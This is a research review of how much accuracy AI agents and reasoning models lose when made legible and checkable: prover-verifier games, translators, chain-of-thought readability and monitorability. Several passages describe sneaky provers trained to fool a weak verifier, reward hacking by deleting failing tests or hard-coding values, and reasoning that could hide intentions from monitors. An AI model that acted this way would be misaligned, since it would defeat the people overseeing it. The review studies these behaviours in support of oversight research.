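# The performance cost of making AI agents follow legible, auditable procedures

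## Legible procedures and how their cost is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files or running programs, and using the results to decide what to do next. Developers can let the agent choose its own method, or they can make it work in steps that a person or a simpler program can read and check. Checkable steps make mistakes and misconduct easier to catch, but they may also make the agent slower, more expensive or less often right. Researchers have begun to measure these drawbacks.

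Repairing a software bug illustrates the difference between a free agent and a fixed workflow. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on certain dates, and the repair counts as a success if the project's automated tests pass afterwards. A free agent gets the report, the code and a command line, and chooses its own steps and tools. It might read three files, guess at a cause, write a small program to reproduce the crash, then drop the guess and start again elsewhere. In a fixed workflow, developers set the sequence in advance, and the model locates the faulty function, writes a patch and runs the tests. The repair system Agentless works in this order, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that it matches more elaborate agents at lower cost. If the workflow also records each step, a reviewer who doubts the repair can go straight to the step where it went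 wrong.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction based on what controls the path, which is prewritten code in a workflow and the model itself in an agent. Many systems fall between the two. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes five levels, from an open instruction through a broad prompt, a list of skills and an executable skill card to a scripted pipeline. A model's level is determined by its scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it tools, prompts, memory and an order of work.

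A legible procedure is a way of working whose steps a person or a weaker program can read, follow and check. One example is a fixed workflow that keeps a record of its steps. Without that record, a fixed workflow may not be legible. Developers can also use training, by giving feedback on each step of the work (process supervision) instead of only on the final result (outcome supervision). Or they can keep the model's written reasoning plain enough for a monitor to understand. A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour.

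### Readable, faithful, checkable, correct

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a bug, and its record of the first step reads: "The crash comes from the date parser, which assumes that February has 28 days." The record is legible because any programmer can understand it. Much of the confusion about legible AI comes from assuming that legibility means more than this.

Readability is the weakest of four properties. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade the readability of a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts, from 0 to 4. A text can earn the top grade even if its reasoning is confused or heads down a wrong path. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output.

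Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The model may have settled on the date parser because the file resembled a buggy one in its training data, and written the remark about February afterwards. The remark would then be readable, and perhaps true, but not faithful. Emmons and colleagues do not measure faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

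A piece of work is checkable if someone other than its maker can tell whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this for a solver and a checker by two conditions. Completeness requires that on every problem the helpful solver's solution is correct and the checker accepts it. Soundness requires that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a solver of the same kind that is trying to fool it. Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so in practice the researchers look for a checker that accepts correct solutions at a high rate and rarely accepts incorrect ones under a limited set of attacks. The definition does not depend on how the solver reached its solution. For example, a test with 29 February can settle whether the patched parser works, regardless of how the model arrived at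 the patch.

Kirchner and colleagues call this property legibility, but Emmons and colleagues use the word only for readability, so two legibility scores may measure different things.

The gap between readable and checkable is widest in logs. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out that a reviewer who can see everything an agent did must still work out which actions support a given conclusion. A single missing field can also make a whole class of rules impossible to check. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that requires a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. If the log has no field for approvals, it cannot show whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

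Finally, correctness is a property of the result, so an unconstrained agent can produce a correct patch without leaving a record, and a patch with a tidy record can still be wrong. Passing the tests is evidence of correctness but doesn't prove it. Anthropic, writing about its own coding agents, still wants human review to check whether a solution fits the wider system.

### The measured cost

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

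cost = free success rate − constrained success rate

Both success rates must come from the same model, on the same tasks, with the same amount of computation. If the free agent repairs 80 of 100 bugs and the constrained agent repairs 76, the performance cost is 4 percentage points. A negative cost means the constraint helped.

The idea comes from the "alignment tax", any extra burden of making an AI system behave as intended. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) defines a performance tax as the drop from a score Z to a lower score Z′, which can also be measured as the extra computation needed to return to Z. If the model must always make two attempts and keep the better one to return to Z, the tax is 100%. A narrower term, the legibility tax, is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give solutions that are checkable as well as correct. Another, the monitorability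 tax, is the performance developers give up, or the extra computation they use, to keep the model's reasoning useful to a monitor.

Comparisons most often violate the condition that both agents get equal computation. Suppose the constrained agent used three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the free agent to reach its 76 repairs. The 4-point figure then understates the performance cost of the constraint. The evaluator has to give the free agent the same tripled budget, to spend on longer reasoning or further attempts. If that raises its repairs from 80 to 86, the performance cost at equal budgets is 10 points.

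Such a lift is realistic. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested a simple strategy on 164 short programming problems. When the model's code failed the example tests, they ran the model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. This did as well as the best published agent designs, one of which cost over 50 times more. Comparing methods at a single budget can still mislead, since one may do better on a small budget and another on a large one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost and look for the designs that no other design beats on both. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive model was in this group on only 1 of 9 benchmarks.

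Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tests agents on working out the value-added tax on a cross-border sale. This takes five decisions: the type of goods, the jurisdiction, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer or seller accounts for the tax. Each decision leaves a record that cites a rule. On 40 invented cases, a single agent with a matched token budget scored 6.5 points below the best workflow, which is a cost of −6.5 by the formula. The confidence interval includes zero, so Santos treats any advantage of the workflow as possibly an effect of budget. The single agent also had to produce the same five records, so the experiment compares two ways of dividing up legible work and does not test an agent that keeps no records.

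A measured performance cost can also be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of bug-repair agents, in which single passes through the same 500 tasks with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A 4-point drop measured from one pass per agent could therefore be entirely chance. If two agents score 80% and 76% on 100 tasks each, treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±11 points. Each agent would need about 820 tasks for that interval to exclude zero. Running both agents on the same tasks, several times each, reduces the number of tasks needed.

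### Three forms of cost

Lost accuracy is the form that the formula captures directly.

How much computation and delay a procedure adds depends on what it requires. Keeping records adds very little. Nian and colleagues describe a system that stops each tool call, checks it against a policy and signs a record of it, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected averaged about 31 tool calls and 426,000 tokens, so at that rate a full signed record would add roughly a quarter of a second to a bug repair. Most of the added computation and delay comes from the extra text the model has to write (plans, explanations, summaries for the next step) and from steps that a particular bug did not need. Even so, a required plan can reduce the total, because agents without one make unnecessary tool calls. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five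 models the same general-assistant tasks under different scaffolds. On the harder tasks, agents that had to write a plan before acting on it averaged 6.4 tool calls and 93 seconds, compared with 22 calls and 151 seconds for agents without that requirement.

The performance loss that is hardest to detect occurs when a procedure keeps the agent from finding a good strategy. If an agent working without the procedure also happens to miss that strategy, comparing their scores won't reveal the loss. Researchers can get indirect evidence of it by running one model under several scaffolds and counting the tasks each one misses. In *ReCreate* (2026), the best of five scaffolds solved 147 software issues, while the five together solved 184. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. Two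 models would have scored 100% with the best scaffold chosen for each task. Some questions about a figure, for instance, could be answered from the code's output without drawing the figure. A workflow that required the agent to render and inspect the figure would have ruled out that strategy.

These counts probably overstate the loss, because five scaffolds also mean five attempts, and results vary by chance from one attempt to the next. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model using a single scaffold solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 76.2% in at least one of five attempts. A typical attempt therefore missed about 17% of the tasks the model could solve, even though the procedure stayed the same. The corresponding share in *ReCreate* is 20%. The models and tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are close enough that retries alone might account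 for much of the loss.

### Why the sign is not settled in advance

One result holds without any experiment. In the terms of Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, an agent's policy is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and the objective J is the total reward the policy can expect. Let F be the set of all policies open to the free agent, and L the subset that keeps to the legible procedure. Every policy in L is also in F, so

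max J over L ≤ max J over F

A constraint cannot raise the best achievable score on a fixed objective, because an unconstrained agent could always follow the same procedure. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) applies this reasoning to workflows in which one underlying model plays every role, and shows that a single agent taking the roles in turn, with the same prompts and tools, produces the same distribution of transcripts.

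Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a related result for agents that pass work on in messages. An agent that sees the full context could write the message itself and then decide exactly as the recipient would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the recipient's.

All of this concerns the best policy, and no real agent is known to find it. Call the best achievable score the ceiling, and the distance by which an agent misses it the shortfall. Then

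cost = drop in the ceiling − drop in the shortfall

Suppose the procedure lowers the maximum number of repairs an agent could make from 95 to 92. The unconstrained agent makes 80 repairs, 15 below its maximum. If the constrained agent falls 16 short of its own maximum, it makes 76 repairs, and the performance cost is 4 points. If the procedure instead keeps it on task and narrows the shortfall to 8, the agent makes 84 repairs, and the cost is −4 points, which is a gain. The theorem holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether the procedure helps or hurts performance.

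A procedure can correct some of the ways agents search badly. Tran and Kiela note that models use long contexts imperfectly, and that their guarantee no longer holds once the relevant facts are effectively lost among irrelevant material. A message that filters out that material may then work better than the full context. More freedom can also hurt performance directly. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* cites a benchmark on which additional tools and evidence enlarged the search space and lowered accuracy.

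In Starace's experiment, requiring agents to plan first hurt one model and helped another. Accuracy on the easier tasks fell from 45.9% to 22.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, a drop of 23.3 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on the harder tasks rose from 69.4% to 86.0%, a gain of 16.6 points. For each model, the effect had the same direction at the other level of difficulty. The agents that didn't have to plan had a somewhat different set of tools, so neither figure isolates the effect of planning. But the difference in tools was the same for both models, so it is unlikely to explain why their results went in opposite directions. The stronger model was the one that benefited, although one might expect structure to help the weaker one.

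Besides helping with search, a constraint can reduce reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measured goal without doing what was wanted. The theorem applies to a fixed objective, but evaluators seldom score exactly the objective they care about. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents score well on benchmarks through shortcuts that would not carry over to real use. In bug repair, an agent can pass the tests by deleting the one that fails or by hard-coding the value it expects. Suppose a reviewer reads each of the constrained agent's patches before the tests run, and as a result only 2 of its 76 passes are reward hacks, compared with 9 of the free agent's 80. The constrained agent has then made 74 real repairs and the free agent 71. The procedure lowers the number of test passes by 4 but raises the number of real repairs by 3.

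## Maths solutions written for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used grade-school word problems to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must be checkable. Each problem has one known numerical answer, so a program can mark the answer while people judge the working. The researchers trained one version of a model only to get the answer right, and another to get it right in a way that a much smaller model could check. The second version solved fewer problems, and this loss is called the legibility tax.

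### A prover and a verifier

The training method is based on the prover-verifier game, which Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A powerful model, the prover, generates an argument for an answer, and a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, decides whether to accept the answer. Because the prover generates an argument whether the answer is right or wrong, the argument helps the verifier only where the verifier can check it independently.

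The aim is a prover and a checker that together meet two conditions for checkability: completeness (the prover is always right and the checker always accepts its solutions) and soundness (the checker accepts no incorrect solution). A prover that gets one problem in ten wrong therefore fails completeness, even if its other nine solutions are flawless and easy to check. Soundness covers only provers of the same family, because the practical question is whether to trust models of a certain size and training.

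Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule first and the prover then makes its best response. A prover that moves second will exploit any weakness in the rule, so only a rule without weaknesses is stable. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models cover a much narrower class of functions, and training finds an equilibrium only approximately, if at all.

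### One round of training

The prover and the verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation spent on a model's initial training on text). The researchers divided the problems into two halves, one for each model, and ran several rounds:

1. They collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
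2. They train a fresh verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to score the correct one higher.
3. They train a fresh prover by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A prompt gives it one of two roles. The helpful prover has to solve the problem and explain every step. The sneaky prover has to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
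4. They stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those incorrect solutions then go into the training data for the next verifier.

The reward in step 3 depends on a solution's relative score s, which is its verifier score minus the average for its batch. If s is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If s is positive, the reward is +s for a solution that fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −s for one that does not.

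Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with relative scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the ones scoring 2 and −1 are correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The second correct solution earns no more than the incorrect ones because the verifier gave it a low score. A prover trained this way has no incentive to find correct answers by methods the verifier can't follow, which is probably one source of the tax.

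The theory calls for a different ordering, in which any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a reward, and training went worse. The two roles soon settled into different writing styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart. A verifier could do well by recognising the style, without checking any maths.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. One from round 3 gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Its arithmetic is correct, but the equation doesn't match the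 wording of the problem. The sneaky prover also needed more training steps with each round to find errors that the verifier would accept.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

The verifier stood in for people, so the researchers also tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback. They left out problems on which a prover's samples were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round.

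Training for correctness alone made the solutions harder to check. They grew longer because the model began solving each problem several ways in one answer, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Contractors checking them became slower and less accurate, making nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where reviewers are most needed.

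Training against the small verifier avoided this. By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. The reward included no human judgments of clarity, so the benefit to people came from training against a small model.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

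### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It broke down when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. In one sample from that run, the prover wrote many lines about introducing "useful notations" and then concluded that the father in the problem had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round.

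Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the work. They also suspect that when the sneaky prover and the verifier are the same size, the prover can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They did not tune the training settings separately for each size, so poor settings could also be the cause.

More recent work supports the first explanation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical and science questions with two verifiers. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76–82% of responses, and the stronger one on 92%. Under the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Under the stronger one, the model kept improving until the end of training.

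This matters for human oversight because developers can enlarge a verifier model when the prover improves, but they can't do the same for a human reviewer. If the results on compute ratios apply at least roughly to people, a technique that works today could fail as models get stronger.

### Sixty per cent against eighty

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the checkable prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a difference of 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes the same result as half the improvement from correctness-only training, which would put the starting model's accuracy near 40%.

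The comparison did not control for computation. The correctness-only model wrote longer solutions and often solved a problem more than once, which gave it more chances to find and fix mistakes. That extra reasoning may account for some of the 20-point gap. Another part may come from using one model as both the helpful prover and the prover trained to give wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the two shared weights.

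Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic problem with the design, which is that the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. A verifier that penalises messy explanations therefore also discourages messy thinking, even when it is useful. They accept that their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic, and suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They also worry that direct pressure on the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions.

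### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried the suggestion. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's text and rewrote the solution for a small verifier. A sneaky translator also received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The rounds then proceeded much as before.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the translation whenever its answer is correct, but the answer need not always be correct. Instead, it must match the solver's answer. They call this requirement faithfulness, although it concerns only the final answer and not whether the text reflects what produced that answer. They prove that the equilibria of the new game are exactly the translators that are checkable and keep the solver's answer.

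Their solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model called Qwen2. These are small and old by current standards. The accuracies on 1,024 test problems were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
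| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

Translation reduced accuracy by one problem in 1,024. But accuracy had little room to fall, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time.

There is only limited evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check them.

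The 34.7-point gap between the solver and the original game is a poor estimate of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee's baseline kept only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness-only training, whereas the original experiment kept half. They point out that their baseline prover did not reason before writing its proof, and say this could be another main cause of the gap. The baseline also had only four rounds of training, compared with the translator's eight, because they stopped it when its sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. It also differed from the original experiment in its learning algorithm, its reward and the information given to the sneaky prover.

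A more informative comparison would use a single prover that reasons freely and then writes a proof, with the verifier seeing only the proof. If this prover reached 57% with the same number of tokens, a separate translator would be unnecessary, because separating the reasoning from the explanation would be enough to remove the loss in accuracy.

The translator also uses computation that the table omits. For every problem, it writes a second text that can be as long as the first. A solver without a translator could use those tokens for another attempt. Translation may therefore replace some of the loss in accuracy with extra computation.

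### What a translation leaves out

One of Kim and Lee's samples casts doubt on the idea that a shorter solution is easier to check. The problem asks for the total number of books a librarian lends over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds, the translator gives the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator, also after eight rounds, gives the same two steps but wrongly answers 126.

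The two texts differ in substance only in their last line, and both omit the sum needed to tell which is correct. A reader can easily do that sum here, but on a harder problem, filling in the missing step would mean solving the problem rather than checking a solution. This is one example and may be unusual. Still, the training rewarded the translator for convincing a particular verifier, and if that verifier can do the addition itself, the reward doesn't require the translator to show it.

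People may not notice such omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to detect errors in its reasoning. They also accepted incomplete reasoning when the missing step seemed too obvious to mention. People could therefore trust a short, tidy translation more without checking it more closely, which is why the lack of a human test matters.

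The translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. Kim and Lee designed the reward to discourage convincing translations of these answers, but with their settings it penalises unconvincing ones more. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation with an above-average verifier score s gets −s instead of +s, while one with a below-average score gets −2. They rescale s to unit variance within each group of four samples, so it cannot exceed about 1.7. Protection against persuasive wrong answers therefore has to come from the verifier.

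Even a perfect translation would show only that the answer is right, not how the solver reached it. The translator is prompted to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether the final answers match, so it could replace a lucky guess with a sound derivation without losing any reward.

The solver's own text is not a dependable record either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes an error in an intermediate step, never corrects it, and still reaches the right answer. Computation outside the written steps must have produced that answer. A translator that tidied the text would probably remove the error, which is the reader's only clue to that computation.

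Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure separately whether a model uses its reasoning and whether that reasoning is sufficient for a reader. For the first, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and see how much the probability of the final answer changes. For the second, they remove the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times. A translation could do very well on the second measure even though it can't have influenced the solver's answer, because the solver had finished before the translator began.

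This may be acceptable for a maths problem, and Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. It is less acceptable for an agent that takes actions as it works. A translated account could prove that a patch to the date parser is correct but omit that the agent opened a file of passwords while looking for the bug. A reviewer checking the agent's conduct would still need its original text and a log of its actions. Using a translator does mean that the solver is never trained to satisfy the verifier, so its reasoning is less likely to become misleading.

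### Does the tax persist in stronger models?

Kim and Lee's small-scale version seems to be the only published repeat of the game. No one appears to have repeated the game, with its human test, on a current model. Grade-school problems would no longer be a good choice for this. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 89.1% on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. Training for correctness on other maths problems raised that to 89.4%. If a prover kept half of that 0.3-point gain, the tax would be about 0.15 points, too little to measure.

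Other studies test parts of the idea on newer models, and their results differ on whether accuracy and legibility conflict. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. They tested reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to the small models (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th of 12 for how useful its reasoning was.

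The pattern had clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate models and ranked first for usefulness. It also wrote much longer reasoning than many of the others, so the drawback in its case may be extra computation rather than lower accuracy. Because the models differ in size, training data and many other ways, we can't conclude from the correlation that making any one of them more legible would lower its accuracy.

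Lee and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they changed the training of a single model. They cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a 3-billion-parameter model continue from there. The larger model earned an extra reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. The legibility tax in this experiment was negative, as this training beat correctness-only training on every maths benchmark they report, for example by 77.0% to 76.2% on MATH-500 and by 92.0% to 89.4% on GSM8K.

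Yu and colleagues also found no clear loss of accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers on 40 kinds of reasoning task, and its written reasoning became less sufficient for a reader on 17 of them. When they added a reward for sufficiency, sufficiency improved and accuracy stayed about the same. On many of the tasks where the reasoning had been poor, the model did about as well when it answered directly, so rewriting the reasoning there should do little harm to accuracy.

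The sneaky prover may explain why these results differ from the original performance loss. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reward depends on the smaller model getting the right answer, so reasoning that helps it will usually be correct. No second model was trained to produce convincing mistakes. The experiment therefore tests whether reasoning can help a weaker reader, but provides little evidence about whether that reader could reject a convincing wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues required both, and resisting deception may account for much of their 20-point loss. An experiment that added and removed the sneaky prover while keeping everything else fixed could settle this.

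The large-scale system most similar to the game writes mathematical proofs. To build it, Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) had experts grade proofs and trained a verifier to predict the grades. They then rewarded a proof generator according to the verifier's scores, and used proofs that were hard to assess to improve the verifier. At first, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade even if it invented the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore trained another model to check that the reported flaws were real, and the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

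Using a lot of computation at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It had no sneaky prover, and its verifier was no smaller than its generator, an arrangement that had failed in Kirchner and colleagues' game. Expert grades probably helped by tying the verifier to a standard outside the game, which a formal proof checker does more strictly. Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model without the verifier, so their result doesn't measure the legibility tax. The task also leaves less room for a tax than word problems do, because proofs are marked on their working, while a word problem can have a right answer with unreadable working.

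## Readable reasoning in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train it on problems with checkable answers and reward it for getting them right, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a reader can follow the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that one of its early reasoning models switched between languages as it worked. The company corrected this with an extra reward and ran a small experiment to measure how much the correction reduced performance.

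### A reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero, one of two models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), earned rewards only for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. The company put no other constraints on the reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of thought might keep the model from finding better ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single solution.

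For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A chain of 400 words with 300 in English earns 0.75 if English is the target. DeepSeek adds this score to the reward for the answer. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct solution half in Chinese earns 1.5, and a wrong one entirely in English earns 1. Under those values, a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, however mixed its language. Kirchner and colleagues' reward was harsher, since a correct solution that the verifier scored poorly earned no more than an incorrect one. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's constraint reduced performance so much less.

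To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model was distilled, meaning it had first learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. Without the reward, its language became steadily less consistent during training. The reward kept consistency stable, left maths scores about the same, and made coding scores slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

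A slight drop on one coding benchmark in one small model could easily be due to chance. The constraint is also weak. It counts words, so nonsense in English would get a full score, and it does not measure whether the reasoning is complete or faithful.

To make R1's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek also started its training with thousands of examples written in a conversational style, and later removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code from the training data. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about two points above R1-Zero. R1 had more training and more varied data than R1-Zero, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability. But any loss from the readability measures was small enough for the rest of the training to make up.

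### The disputed 53 per cent

Jose (2025) reported a much larger figure in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another open reasoning model, often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters before returning to a coherent final answer. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility and had the model answer from what remained, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggested that the unreadable text helped the model answer correctly, and that requiring readable reasoning might greatly reduce accuracy.

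Jose tested R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions, removing the multiple-choice options to make them harder, and collected three responses to each. GPT-4o graded the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text, and R1 averaged 4.3.

Jose had used a copy of R1 run by a hosting company, and hosts can configure the same model differently. Another researcher later ran Jose's code with a different host and got quite different results:

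| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

If the roughly 300 responses per host are treated as independent samples, correct answers rose by 3.9 points with a margin of error of about 8, so the rise could be due to chance. Incorrect answers fell by 11.5 points with a similar margin, so that change is less likely to be chance. The most likely explanation is that something in the original host's setup damaged both the reasoning and the answers. Both hosts appear to have compressed the model to the same numerical precision, so compression alone probably isn't the cause.

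The least legible responses also tended to be the least accurate. About 70% of the original responses that scored 7 or more for illegibility were incorrect. On questions where the original reasoning averaged at least 7, 78% of the original answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of the second host's answers. Some of that improvement would probably have appeared with any host, because questions chosen for going badly the first time tend to go better the second time.

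Jose found the re-run convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also accepted that it would have been right to test each host's copy of the model for capability before relying on it. Other readers had pointed out that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some text that was legible but hard to follow.

Jose still maintains models get some use out of illegible reasoning. The results for QwQ may depend less on the host, although Jose isn't confident of this. Jose also argues that unreadable text can help a model even if readable text would have helped it more, and that this would still be a problem for anyone monitoring the model.

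That argument separates two claims that the 53% figure tends to blur. Consider three accuracies for the same model on the same questions:

- *a*, when it uses illegible reasoning
- *b*, when the experimenter cuts off the illegible part
- *c*, when it uses legible reasoning instead

Illegible text helps if *a* is greater than *b*, but it beats legible text only if *a* is greater than *c*. The accuracy lost by requiring legibility is *a* − *c*. If accuracy were 60% with illegible text (*a*), 30% without it (*b*) and 65% with legible text (*c*), the illegible text would add 30 points, but replacing it with legible text would add 5 more.

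Jose's 53% figure compares *a* with *b*. Cutting off readable reasoning partway through would also lower accuracy, because the model would lose the reasoning it had yet to do. The figure therefore wouldn't show how much performance a developer would lose by requiring readable reasoning, even if the original host's setup had been sound. The re-run comes closer to comparing *a* with *c*, and its result favours legible text, but it changed the host as well as the legibility.

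In another experiment, more directly relevant to performance, Jose collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. There was very little relationship overall, though on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility. This gives no sign that legibility reduces accuracy on average, but it is only a correlation. A firmer test would discard responses until a grader accepted one as legible, then compare the accepted responses with unrestricted ones that used the same number of tokens.

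### Legibility across models and during training

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether more capable models reason less readably. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of 12 open models, the most accurate model ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped weaker models finish a problem. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training a model to get more answers right can make its reasoning more useful to a monitor.

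The negative correlation between accuracy and usefulness across the 12 models was almost as strong after controlling for the length of the reasoning, so length does not explain the ranking. Short reasoning does seem to omit steps that a weaker model needs, though. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh for usefulness. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second, although it was only eighth for accuracy. The ranking is somewhat relevant to oversight, because weak monitors checked maths and logic better when the reasoning scored well for usefulness. The link was weaker for reasoning that depended mostly on facts.

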